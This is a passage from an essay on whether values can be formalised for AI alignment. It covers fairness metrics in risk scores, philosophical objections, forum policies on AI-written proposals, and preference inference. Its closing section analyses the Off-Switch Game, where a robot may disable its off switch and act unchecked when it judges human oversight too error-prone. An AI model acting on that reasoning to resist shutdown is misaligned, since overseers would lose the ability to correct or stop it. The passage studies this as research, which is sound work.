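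P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that such replacements change the subject. If people are puzzled about an ordinary concept, an exact scientific substitute doesn't address what puzzled them. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. Carnap answered that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes, but some jobs need a special tool. As De Benedetto (2023) explains, Carnap judged a concept's exactness relative to a task, so an explication replaces a concept inadequate for a particular task with a better one.

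This answer works well for zoology, where everyone can agree on the task, but less well for values, where people often disagree about it. Suppose an economist replaces "how well off people are" with their yearly income. The new concept is exact and simple. It is also fruitful, because economists can state many laws about income, and in many cases it is similar enough to the old one. A sick person with a high income can still complain that the economist has stopped talking about how well off they are. The four criteria don't settle whether this complaint matters, because that depends on whether the economist is forecasting car sales or deciding who should get help.

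Carnap's criteria are also in tension with each other. An exact concept has to draw a line where the vague one drew none, so the two can't match completely. People would learn little from a formal version that matched their judgement in every case. A useful one should sometimes give results they don't expect, and someone then has to decide whether each of those results is a discovery or an error. It was a discovery that whales aren't fish, but if someone defines happiness as the number of smiles per day and finds that a drugged population is the happiest, that is an error. Both results depart from ordinary usage, and nobody can tell from the definitions alone which one is the error.

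### Fairness in numbers

Fairness in risk prediction is a good test of these arguments, because people formalised a value, proved something important about it and still had to argue about what it meant. Some American courts use scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica concluded that one such tool, COMPAS, was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups.

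Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the two claims are related. Her equation uses four quantities, which apply to each group separately:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group that goes on to reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders who had a low-risk label.
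- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but had a high-risk label.

They always satisfy this equation:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from counting people. In a group of *N*, *Np*(1 − FNR) reoffenders get a high-risk label. For each of them, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people with the same label who do not reoffend. Multiplying that number by that ratio gives the number of false alarms, and dividing by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

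Northpointe's standard requires the same positive predictive value (PPV) in both groups, and ProPublica's requires the same false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR). Suppose the PPV is 0.8 and the FNR is 0.2 in both groups, but half of group A reoffends and only a fifth of group B does.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk label | 400 | 160 |
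| Everyone with a high-risk label | 500 | 200 |
| False alarms | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk label in group A as in group B. This can happen without anyone intending it, and no adjustment to the tool can remove it unless the PPV or FNR changes. Apart from special cases such as perfect prediction, a tool can meet both standards only if the base rates are equal. In the Florida data that ProPublica used, the recorded rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the PPV and FNR were the same for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

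ProPublica and Northpointe seemed to disagree about whether COMPAS was fair, but each had correctly described a different property of it. No tool could have been fair in both senses, and prose would hardly have revealed this. The case supports the argument that stating an idea formally exposes problems its author had missed.

The equation doesn't determine what a court should do next. Chouldechova lists three options, each of which gives up one kind of equality. The first is to keep the PPV at 0.8 in both groups and bring group A's false positive rate down to 5%. With the invented numbers, this would raise group A's false negative rate to 80%, so the tool would miss 400 of the group's 500 reoffenders. The second option is to accept the unequal false positive rates in the table. If a high-risk label adds a year to a sentence, then people in group A who would not have reoffended serve an average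 of 1.8 months more than their counterparts in group B.

The third option is to let the PPV differ. If someone could build a tool with a 5% false positive rate and a 20% false negative rate in both groups, a high-risk label would be right 94% of the time in group A and 80% in group B. People in group B could then object that the court treats their less reliable labels as equally good. Chouldechova, who writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", suggests that the third option may be the best in some cases, because the other two can reduce unequal punishment among people who reoffend while increasing it among those who do not, or the reverse. That is a reason for someone who cares most about unequal punishment.

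She also sets aside a fourth definition, under which the same share of each group gets a high-risk label. The invented tool fails this definition too, since it labels 50% of group A and 20% of group B high-risk. She excludes the definition because it suits hiring or admissions but is hard to justify for predicting crime. She needed this informal judgement about adequacy to decide which definitions to prove a theorem about.

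The symbols raise the same problem. The data record which people were caught reoffending, and Chouldechova warns that many offenders never are. According to the FBI statistics she cites, the police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If 500 people in each group of 1,000 reoffend, but the police catch 80% of them in one group and 40% in the other, the recorded base rates are 40% and 20%, although the true rates are equal. The equation still holds for the records. But someone who took *p* for the true rate of reoffending would attribute the conflict to a difference between the groups, when it came from policing.

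### Whether values resist exact statement

Some philosophers would say this was bound to happen, because values can't be stated exactly. Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that an educated person looks for only as much precision as the subject allows. He thought it as foolish to demand proofs from an orator as to accept merely plausible reasoning from a mathematician. He also thought that ethics allows only rough generalisations, because even good things sometimes do harm, as when people are ruined by their wealth or courage. Later in the book, he wrote that a general law will sometimes go wrong, and that a fair-minded judge then corrects it as the lawmaker would have done. He compared this to the soft lead ruler used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape of the stone.

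This is good advice, but it doesn't include a way to tell how much precision a given question allows. Few people in 2015 would have guessed that a dispute about fair treatment in court contained a short piece of algebra, and the only way to find out was to try stating the dispute mathematically.

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell made the stronger claim that nobody can codify the outlook of a morally good person. He argued that however carefully someone writes the rules, following them mechanically will be wrong in some cases, and the writer will recognise this without having changed their mind about what matters. The villagers' formula is an example, since its author could discover that it ignores who explains the facts to people and see at once that this matters.

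McDowell expected readers to object that if good people follow no rule, they can't be acting consistently or rationally. He answered with Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to add 2, continues correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is going on in the same way. Any further rule the teacher offers can also be misunderstood, so even in arithmetic people rely on a shared sense of what counts as the same. McDowell concluded that it is a prejudice to demand an explicit rule before calling moral judgement rational.

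This is a strong argument against the view that an idea without a formula has no definite content, but a weaker one against formalising values. If arithmetic also rests on a shared sense of how to go on, people have still formalised it, so something else has to explain why values would be different. McDowell's evidence for the difference is that moral codes keep running into exceptions. This shows that the codes people have written so far were incomplete, and perhaps that any code short enough for a person to write would be. A much longer one, such as a program that learned from millions of examples, might still do better. If McDowell is right about every possible code, such a program would eventually go wrong too, which would be a reason not to rely on it without supervision. Writing draft codes would still be worthwhile, because people learn something from each exception they find.

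The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Inequality Reexamined* (1992) that if an idea is essentially ambiguous, a precise formulation should try to capture the ambiguity instead of hiding it. He rejected an assumption that both sides often share, that formalizing a vague idea must remove its vagueness. One tool he used to capture ambiguity was the partial ordering, a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked.

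In the village example, suppose one option ranks above the other only if it wins both by majority and by total score. Keeping the well then ranks higher when the villagers have no special information, and digging ranks higher when they know only about the arsenic. Once they also know about the filter, the majority and the totals disagree, so neither option ranks above the other. The rule is exact, but it doesn't rank the options in this last case because the original idea, doing what the village would want, doesn't settle that case either.

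The same approach works for risk scores. One tool counts as fairer than another only if it has a smaller gap between the groups in both PPV and false positive rate. The tool in the table has no gap in PPV and a gap of 15 percentage points in false positive rate. A tool with a gap of 5 points in PPV and 20 in false positive rate is less fair by this rule. The imagined tool with equal error rates has a gap of 14 points in PPV and none in false positive rate, so it is neither fairer nor less fair than the one in the table.

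A partial ordering can therefore show that vague values have an exact form, but somebody still has to judge informally which measures belong on the list. Adding a third measure can leave more pairs unranked but never fewer, and dropping one can settle a dispute that should have stayed open. The village also has to decide what to do about its well. Sen argued that people can reasonably choose any option that no other option beats, just as a donkey between two haystacks should eat from either one instead of starving. In the third case both options qualify, so the villagers, or a machine acting for them, would have to choose on some other ground.

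### Judging a formalism without agreed criteria

An exchange on an AI forum shows how these problems appear when someone tries to formalise values as a whole. One participant claimed that people could define the alignment problem without fuzzy words such as "happiness" or "value". In the participant's definition, a human H prefers some of a machine R's actions to others. R can ask H which action is preferable, infer H's preferences from behaviour, explain consequences to H or switch itself off. A perfect R always chooses the action H prefers most, and the goal is to build a machine as close to that as possible.

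Another participant replied that "preference" was just as hard to define as "value". If H says one thing and does another, R has to decide which counts, and no technical fact settles that. H may also regret a choice, or be unable to understand a plan more complicated than any human could make. If two humans disagree, R needs some way to choose between them. The critic's broader objection was that nobody has reasonable criteria for judging whether a formalism of values is fit for use, and that such criteria are needed before asking for an adequate one. In the critic's view, a usable formalism would at least have to rule out widespread fates worse than death, including those nobody has thought of yet, and a small mistake in defining them could allow a very large number of cases.

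The sketch's author answered that a formalism that saves more lives is better than one that saves fewer, and that people can start with something simple and improve it. This criterion ranks some proposals, but it assumes that people will survive the early versions and be able to tell which one did better. It also counts only lives, and the critic had already objected that some fates are worse than death.

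The critic was right that there is no agreed test for accepting a formalism of values, but the exchange shows that people can reject one without such a test. The critic needed only to ask what R should do when H's words and actions disagree. The sketch made this question easy to ask because it listed asking and inferring as separate actions, so even a poor sketch can be worth writing. It is much harder to know when no objections remain. The Church-Turing thesis is supported by Turing's argument and has survived 90 years of searching for counterexamples, during which a mistake would have invalidated only a few theorems. A new formalism of values would have no such record, and if a powerful system were already acting on it, the first counterexample could be a disaster.

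## Whether readers owe feedback to informal proposals

Judging a proposal takes time whether or not it contains mathematics, and time spent on one stranger's proposal can't be spent on another's. The formality requirement is easier to defend as a way to ration that time than as a claim about what people are able to judge. A rationing rule can be wrong about some ideas and still be justified if it leaves readers with better proposals overall than they would otherwise have had.

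### How a demand for mathematics can save time

Screening means using an easily seen feature of a text to decide whether to read it closely. For example, anyone can see in a few seconds whether a proposal contains definitions and equations. Screening for them helps only if good proposals contain them more often than bad ones do.

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used education to show why such a feature can be informative even if it is useless in itself. Suppose a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive one is worth 1, but employers can't tell which is which. Each unit of education costs a productive worker 0.5 in money and effort, and an unproductive worker 1. Employers offer a wage of 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units, and 1 to everyone else. Productive workers study because it costs them 0.75 and raises their wage by 1, while unproductive workers don't because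 it would cost them 1.5 for the same raise. Employers can now tell the two groups apart by their education, although nobody has learned anything useful. If an invention cut the cost of education to a tenth for everyone, both groups would study and employers could no longer tell them apart.

Putting an idea into mathematics can signal that the idea is definite, because an author with a definite idea can usually define its terms more easily than one who has only a feeling of insight. But it is also easier for anyone who has studied mathematics, whether their idea about values is good or bad.

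In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 proposals are promising, and each proposal takes an hour to read. If readers demand mathematics, half of the promising proposals include it, as do 5% of the other 980. Once language models arrive, 80% of the promising proposals and 60% of the others can include plausible notation.

| | No demand | Demand for mathematics | Same demand, with language models |
|---|---|---|---|
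| Proposals to read | 1,000 | 59 | 604 |
| Promising ones among them | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Share that is promising | 2% | 17% | under 3% |
| Promising ideas lost | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Hours per promising idea | 50 | 6 | 38 |

Before language models, a reader with 59 hours would find about one promising idea by picking proposals at random, and ten by reading only those with mathematics. That rule misses half of the promising ideas, but this is no objection for a reader who couldn't have read all 1,000 proposals anyway. It becomes a serious objection for the field if everyone uses the same rule, because nobody then finds the other ten. Those are among the 941 proposals without mathematics, where finding each one would take 94 hours on average. If some readers instead used a screen that was unrelated to mathematics and also kept half of the promising ideas, and each group read everything its screen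 kept, only about five of the 20 would be missed.

When authors use language models, requiring mathematics hardly helps the reader. In 59 hours, the reader gets through a tenth of the 604 texts and finds one or two promising ideas, which is hardly better than picking at random. This result depends mostly on the invented figure of 60% for the share of weaker authors who manage plausible notation. If only 10% did, 16 of 114 proposals would be promising, or 14%, and the requirement would still be worthwhile.

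### Mathematics that a chatbot wrote

In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, the pseudonymous LessWrong member eggsyntax (2025) warned that a growing number of people wrongly believed they had made a scientific breakthrough with a chatbot's help. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind a chatbot.) The post was a companion to *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, for people whose chatbot had chosen a name for itself and thanked them for its new identity.

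The warning says the typical signs of a false breakthrough are that a chatbot has confirmed the discovery in a long conversation, that the author has published no peer-reviewed work in the area, and that the chatbot may have helped put the ideas into mathematical terms. Under the formality requirement, that last sign would have counted in the author's favour.

Authors who recognise themselves in the list should first show the work to a different model that knows nothing about them, without saying it is theirs, because models tend to praise their users' ideas. They should then state a testable, quantitative hypothesis and publish their prediction before running an experiment. They should wait until after the experiment to write the shortest, simplest version they can and ask people for feedback. The advice about experiments fits values badly, because it is hard to think of an experiment that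 would show whether an AI should do what people would want if they knew more.

One commenter objected that real science often has no quantitative hypothesis and sometimes no experiment. This was very probably Charlie Steiner, since another commenter refers to a similar comment by him. Steiner had asked Q Home for useful mathematics three years earlier. The objector still thought the steps had a social purpose, because they let an author convince scientists without making them do much work. In the objector's view, authors really need to have worked hard to make an idea useful to others, which usually means making it as precise and quantitative as they can and comparing it with the best existing theory.

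This is a better argument for the formality requirement than the claim that nobody can judge prose. It also explains why chatbot mathematics doesn't satisfy the requirement. If a chatbot produces three pages of notation in a minute, the author has done very little work, and a reader who wants to know whether the symbols mean anything has more work to do than before.

In reply, eggsyntax agreed with most of this, but worried that people fooled by a chatbot would use any exception to decide that their own idea needed no test. A rule for discouraging thousands of mistaken authors may have to be cruder than a good account of how science works.

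A long and varied list of references used to suggest that an author had spent time in a library, but it may be losing that value too. ChEnected's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) reports that papers written with the help of language models cite a wider range of sources, including more books. The researchers who found this could not check whether the citations were appropriate.

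### What forums ask of newcomers

In draft guidance from 2023, LessWrong's moderators said they might reject a first post for ignoring well-known replies to its argument, reasoning badly, saying too little, being rude or being hard to read. Their published reasons do not include a lack of mathematics. They wanted newcomers to make the point of a first post clear within about three sentences, and compared the post to an application essay. They held posts about AI to a higher standard because there were so many of them.

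One of the moderators also suggested that after a failed post about AI, people should read background material for about 16 hours, spend another four hours thinking about one question they can't yet answer, and then write up the result. This effort would also show that the writer is serious, but someone without mathematical training can do it, and the reading would probably improve the post.

The guidance comes closest to requiring formality where it criticizes proposals to make an AI do something that merely sounds helpful as an English sentence. The moderator objected that such a sentence contains many hidden assumptions, and that its author never explains how to get the AI to do even approximately what the sentence describes. Pseudocode with one impossible line, like the villagers' program, would partly answer this objection by showing where the difficulty is.

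Moderators reject some newcomers' posts about AI because they aren't good enough or because a language model may have written them, and reject other posts because they are hard to read. When BJ3383 (2025) submitted *A revisit to Redox/Hydrolysis*, the moderators replied that the opening didn't explain the overall goal, and recommended that newcomers with complex ideas put their strongest argument in the introduction. Another standard label is "Difficult to evaluate, with potential yellow flags". One post with this label, *Ok/OR; Supra Causal Non-Linear Reality Authorship, The real Roko's Basilisk*, begins with someone offering the universe a deal in January 1991.

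A more coherent author answered a "yellow flags" notice with an essay, *Language is not a compression algorithm for anxiety*. The author paraphrases the notice as saying that speculative theories take too long to evaluate and that most similar ones had been wrong. The author accepted that the moderators had been respectful and that some filter is necessary, but argued that this one treats hard-to-evaluate ideas as probably false. The author added that a new idea about alignment might "arrive in prose before it arrives in proofs", and that missing it could be catastrophic, whereas following a few dead ends would do little harm.

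The essay suggests that a forum might have rejected Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Turing's abstract machines, but both were mathematics from the start, so they would have met a requirement for mathematics. The essay's point about wasted effort is better, but it omits that a reader who follows a dead end also leaves some other proposal unread. In the invented example, an hour spent on texts without mathematics is about a sixteenth as productive as an hour spent on texts with it, at least before language models. It makes sense to spend the first 59 hours on the texts with mathematics and then, if a single good idea is worth 94 hours to the field, to go on to the others. This fits well with the essay's suggestions to create a separate place for unfinished ideas and to use labels that distinguish a polished theory from an early attempt.

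Since 2025, the forums have been more concerned with who wrote a text than with how formal it is. In March of that year, LessWrong barred first-time authors from including any AI-written text. Established members could use AI as an assistant if they added significant value, vouched for everything, and spent at least a minute on every 50 words. A 2,000-word essay would therefore take at least 40 minutes, but this small effort isn't a signal in Spence's sense because readers can't see whether the author made it. *LLM acceptable use policy*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, defends such rules by arguing that readers waste time on unfiltered AI text before realising they could have ignored it.

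LessWrong's moderators later admitted that they had enforced their rules mostly consistently on newcomers and very inconsistently on everyone else. In March 2026, they told authors to put AI text in labelled blocks and extended automatic rejection to established members' posts that score too high on an AI-text detector. They also said they would lower the threshold. They explained that readers want to know what a person actually thinks, and that it is bad if an author asked to defend a sentence turns out not to have written or believed it. One commenter called writing something yourself "a proof-of-work that LLM use radically reduces, if not destroys".

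Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI systems, complained that the new rules seemed to cover several of his own popular posts, which he had written with a good deal of AI help. The moderators found that the detector flagged none of them and told him the posts were fine. The rules also let authors develop arguments with a model if they write the text themselves. A newcomer could apparently take a formal argument from a chatbot and explain it in their own words, so the rules do much more to restore the effort of writing prose than the effort of producing mathematics.

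The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, first asked authors to disclose their use of AI. Some who had barely used it disclosed it unnecessarily, while others posted low-effort AI text with a note claiming that they had edited it substantially. One would expect this of a signal that takes no effort to fake. In July 2026 the moderators switched to automatic labels based on a detector.

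SocArXiv, an online archive for social science papers, went further for a while. Its director, Cohen (2026), reports that it turned away new papers on AI models and the future of AI for about three months from November 2025, with case-by-case exceptions for some empirical research on AI in society. This was meant to relieve the moderators and give them time to write a policy. The archive was screening by topic, so it would have refused a paper on these subjects regardless of its quality or whether it contained proofs.

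### Who should do the work

The most obvious objection to demanding mathematics is that it burdens people who never learned it. Suppose that in the invented example, the ten promising authors who supplied mathematics were the ten who had studied it. The demand would then have selected among the promising proposals entirely by education, and Q Home would have been in the half that nobody read.

One critic of LessWrong's 2023 guidance thought that people on the forum resented academics for ignoring them because they lacked degrees and publications, yet were now turning newcomers away for not having read the forum's own canon. The critic added that explaining familiar ideas to outsiders helps people find mistakes in them. A moderator answered that this works while newcomers are few compared with existing members, but not when newcomers threaten to outnumber them. Another member denied wanting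 academic approval. The critic was right that explaining can help, but the twentieth newcomer with the same argument is unlikely to teach anyone much.

Another argument for putting most of the burden on authors is that their effort can save readers more time than it takes. If an author spends two extra hours on a text and saves each of 100 readers five minutes, the readers save more than eight hours in total. This justifies asking for a clear summary, an example and defined terms. It justifies asking for mathematics only where mathematics makes the text quicker to understand, and for many readers it makes the text slower to understand.

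A clear summary also differs from a signal that takes effort to produce, because it lets a reader judge the idea itself, if only roughly, rather than its presentation. Suppose a reader spends three minutes on each of 1,000 summaries, or 50 hours in all, and keeps 14 of the 20 promising proposals and a tenth of the rest. Reading the remaining 112 proposals, at an hour each, brings the total to 162 hours, or about 12 hours per promising idea. That is twice as long as when readers demanded mathematics before language models, but a third as long as when they demand it afterwards, and fewer good ideas are lost than under the original demand. The comparison assumes that people can recognise a promising idea from three sentences, and experiments on how often reviewers agree give some reason to doubt this.

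Authors often mind silence more than criticism. One LessWrong author complained that a post could take hours to write, only for a reader to look at it for ten seconds and downvote it in one. Another member replied that authors get points for value, not effort, just as people at a food market don't care how long the cook spent in the kitchen. The author answered that nobody had to buy the cook's sandwiches, but it would help to know whether they needed heating up. The author asked only for a "Difficult to Parse" button, or room for a short link to an earlier post with the same idea.

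It seems reasonable to want feedback on an informal proposal. Silence can mean that nobody read the text, that people read it and thought it worthless, or that they liked it and had nothing to add, and an author should respond to each of these differently. One person who had developed a theory with a chatbot's help wrote to several experts. None replied, and he or she could only guess that they were swamped with similar-looking nonsense. A moderator can give a standard reason for rejection in seconds, which rules out some of these explanations but may not be enough. *Issue with AI alignment* is by a newcomer whose post LessWrong had rejected. He didn't mind being told he was a "nut job", but wanted an explanation he could understand, which can take longer to write than the post took to read.

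Whether anyone owes him that explanation depends on what they have agreed to do. A funder that invites proposals has asked people to put in work, so it should read what they send or say beforehand what it won't read. A member who clicks on a post has made no such commitment. But a reader who stops because there are no equations should at least not tell others that the idea is bad, since they haven't read enough to judge it.

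Forums can also offer easier ways to ask for feedback. A 2023 guide for LessWrong users recommended chat servers, short informal posts and trusted friends. It also mentioned a button that sends a draft to the forum's staff, who, according to the guide, replied in depth within a day or two. Only members with at least 100 points of karma, the forum's measure of approval, could use the button, so it wasn't available to the people most likely to need help with a first proposal.

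### Whether mathematics earns a reading

An author who puts an idea into mathematics might expect someone to read it. Someone on LessWrong asked whether anybody was employed to keep up with all of the best formal research on AI alignment, meaning research agendas that involve at least some proofs and belong to a known person or organisation. The asker doubted that any single person still understood all of it. Nate Soares of MIRI had written a description of John Wentworth's research, and Wentworth had replied that it didn't match his current priorities.

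Nobody in the thread named a person with such a job. One commenter instead asked why the question was limited to proofs. None of the modestly promising AI alignment ideas the commenter knew of had started out in mathematical terms, and the commenter thought that adding mathematics to ideas from machine learning or psychology confused people more often than it helped them. One quiet thread is weak evidence, and many people may each read some of the work even if nobody's job is to read all of it. Still, if one prominent researcher can misjudge another's priorities, an unknown author shouldn't count on a theorem to attract a careful reader.

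Language models are likely to make this worse. The mathematician Terence Tao discusses the problem in a 2026 paper summarised in the annotated bibliography *LLM research*. If AI systems helped to produce a vast number of proofs that nobody read or understood, they would solve many problems without benefiting the mathematical community. A correct proof settles whether the theorem is true, but readers still have to work out what it means and why it matters.

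Another way to share the burden is to have someone else do the formalising. One commenter on the EA Forum proposed a "formalization office" that would check alignment researchers' results and put them into formal terms. The commenter complained that it shouldn't take months for someone else to formalise one of Wentworth's results. Q Home had asked for similar help on a smaller scale.

An office like this would remove much of the unfairness, but it would have to ration its time. If it had four employees who each worked 1,600 hours a year, and formalising one proposal took 40 hours, it could handle 160 proposals a year. If it chose them at random from the 1,000 proposals in the invented example, about three would be promising. To do better, its staff would have to judge proposals while they were still informal, which the formality requirement was supposed to spare people. They would also need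 the author's help to check that the formal version was adequate. Programs that translate prose into logic may reduce the 40 hours, but somebody would still have to make that check.

The office makes most sense as a second stage. Readers would first pick out informal ideas that look promising, and specialists would then work out what follows from them. The commenter seems to have had established researchers in mind, whose ideas have already passed the first stage.

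### Ninety-four papers about values

We might expect people who demand mathematics from outsiders to define values carefully in their own field. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined whether alignment researchers do. The team, from Google Research, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, started with four highly cited papers, mostly on training AI systems with human feedback. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 citing those four, sorted them by number of citations, and discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two team members read each paper and answered 13 questions about it.

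| Finding | Share of the 94 papers |
|---|---|
| Neither define nor describe values | 79% |
| Treat values as measurable | 90% |
| Use preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% |
| Use utility maximisation, openly or implicitly | 87% |
| Name no specific group whose values the AI should follow | 91% |

Most of the papers measure something they never define. Typically, a person or another language model compares two answers and picks the better one, and the researchers use many such choices to train the system. Each step can be mathematically exact even though nobody has said whether a person who picks the more flattering answer is expressing a value or a weakness. Only 29 of the 94 papers say how many people rated the answers, and the number was usually below 100.

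The 79% is less certain than it looks. In only 75% of cases, the two readers of a paper agreed on whether it defined values. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.22, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa tends to be low when most answers are the same, but an adjusted version gives 0.50, which is still not high. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but the 15 figures in their table average 70%. The choice of starting papers also made preferences likely to dominate. A sample that began with MIRI's work would probably have contained more theorems and fewer human raters.

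Mathematics is a poor sign that an author has said exactly what values are, because papers full of formulas often leave that out. Smart and colleagues add that formulas can also protect a very simple picture of human nature from criticism, since people outside the field find them hard to follow. A philosopher or an anthropologist might see at once what is wrong with the picture if someone described it in words.

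Q Home had to explain an undefined idea about values in mathematics, while researchers who left values undefined got their papers published and cited. This isn't necessarily a double standard, because many of those researchers promise something narrower than an account of values. One of the four starting papers states that its method aligns a model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly the company's raters and researchers, and not with human values in general. Another paper in the sample says its approach doesn't require solving human values first. A reader can check whether a method makes a model's answers more popular with raters without knowing what a value is, but Q Home's essay offered nothing comparable to check.

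The study also didn't look at informal proposals or how readers treated them, and the people who cite papers on human feedback may never have asked anyone for mathematics. To establish a double standard, someone would have to show the same readers two versions of one idea about values, one in plain prose and one with notation around the same undefined term, and see which version they were willing to discuss.

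## What happened when proposals about values were put into mathematics

Many alignment papers leave values undefined, but some researchers have turned a whole idea about values into mathematical definitions and worked out what follows. Authors and critics have written enough about several of these attempts for readers to compare what the mathematics added with what it left out.

### Learning what people want from what they do

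People can't write down everything they care about, so researchers have proposed that a machine should watch what people do and infer what they want. The usual technique, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a rule, called a reward function, that gives each action a number and explains the person's behaviour. It normally assumes that people choose the best action, perhaps with some random error.

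People make systematic mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods such as wine. A machine that treated every bid as evidence of what the bidder wants would infer that how much people value wine depends on their social security number. The obvious improvement is to infer people's mistakes together with their values.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) tested this idea by describing a person in two parts. The reward function *R* is what the person wants. The planner *p* turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases and oversights. The behaviour is a policy π, a list of what the person does in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the person if *p*(*R*) = π.

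Suppose someone always picks tea over coffee. At least three pairs fit:

| Person | Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational tea-lover | Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Perfectly anti-rational coffee-lover | Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Creature of habit with no preferences | Picks tea whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching her for longer doesn't help. Asking her doesn't help either, because an answer is also behaviour. For example, a perfectly anti-rational coffee-lover who wanted to tell the truth would say that she preferred tea.

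The general proof takes one line. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. A robot that doesn't know which reward function is right can do badly. Suppose it has to serve the person a drink, and the right drink is worth 1 point and the wrong one −1. If the robot serves tea to a coffee-lover, it does 2 points worse than it could have. If it flips a coin, it does 1 point worse on average, whichever drink the person likes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that no policy can guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible loss.

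Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when many theories fit their data, doesn't work here. It doesn't single out the tea-lover, which most people would say is obviously the best explanation. They measured the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The three kinds of pair in the table are all close to that minimum, because each needs only the behaviour program and a few more lines, such as "give 1 point to whatever this program does, then pick the action with the most points".

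A realistic description of a person must also specify which choices are mistakes and how large they are, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect bids for chocolate more than bids for wine. Suppose the creature of habit takes 1,000,050 bits to describe and the realistic person takes 1,000,500. If each extra bit halves the probability, as it does in AIXI, the realistic description starts out 2⁴⁵⁰ times less likely. No observation can make up the difference, because both descriptions predict the same behaviour.

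Simplicity is also not enough to tell a realistic description from its opposite. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour the same, because the two changes cancel out. The program gets only slightly longer, but it now describes a person who hates everything they appear to love and consistently fails to avoid it.

Armstrong and Mindermann note that David Hume had already argued that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions. The tea example makes much the same point without symbols. The mathematics was more useful for the argument about simplicity. In ordinary speech, the simplest explanation is that the person loves tea, and only an exact definition of simplicity shows that habit is about as simple an explanation.

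Even so, part of the argument remains informal. Armstrong and Mindermann conjectured, but didn't prove, that a realistic description must be longer than the other pairs. They supported this in prose, partly by pointing out that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about what is rational. They also didn't define a "reasonable" description of a person, because a definition would probably already solve the problem. Their programming language has to be "reasonable" too, since someone could invent one in which the right description is a single character. The result about opposites depends only on the assumption about the language, and it is enough to show that favoring simplicity won't identify people's values.

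Armstrong and Mindermann still had hope for the project. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few will be enough. One might be that people usually choose the drink they like. This rules out the anti-rational coffee-lover, but deciding whether it is true of a particular person, such as someone with an addiction, again takes informal judgement.

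The more recent *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) found a milder problem that arises even when people make no mistakes. If an action is best under both a person's real goal and another possible goal, seeing the person take it can't make a machine certain which goal is the real one. Suppose a guest who prefers tea always asks for it, while a guest who likes tea and coffee equally asks for each half the time. If a host thinks the two kinds of guest are equally likely and then hears a request for tea, the probability that this guest prefers tea rises to two thirds. The paper's remedy is for people to choose actions partly to inform the machine, and for the machine to interpret them with that in mind.

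### Whether a machine would let people switch it off

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep machines under control by turning off the power at strategic moments. People later argued in prose about whether an intelligent machine would let itself be turned off. Some thought it would have no reason to resist unless someone had programmed it to protect itself. Others, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, thought almost any goal would give it a reason, because a machine told to fetch coffee, for example, can't do so once it is off.

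*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) turned this argument into a small game. A robot is considering an action and isn't sure how much the action is worth to a human. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the human to allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do as well as possible for the human.

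Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, which is better than switching off, worth 0. If the human makes no mistakes, waiting is worth 5 on average, because the human allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −8. The robot therefore does best by waiting and leaving the switch alone.

Now let the human make the wrong decision with probability *e*. Half the time the action is good, and the human allows it with probability 1 − *e*. The other half of the time it is bad, and the human wrongly allows it with probability *e*. The value of waiting is

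½ × 10 × (1 − *e*) − ½ × 8 × *e* = 5 − 9*e*

This falls below 1 when *e* is above 4/9, and the robot then does better to act without waiting. It also becomes less tolerant of human error as it becomes more confident:

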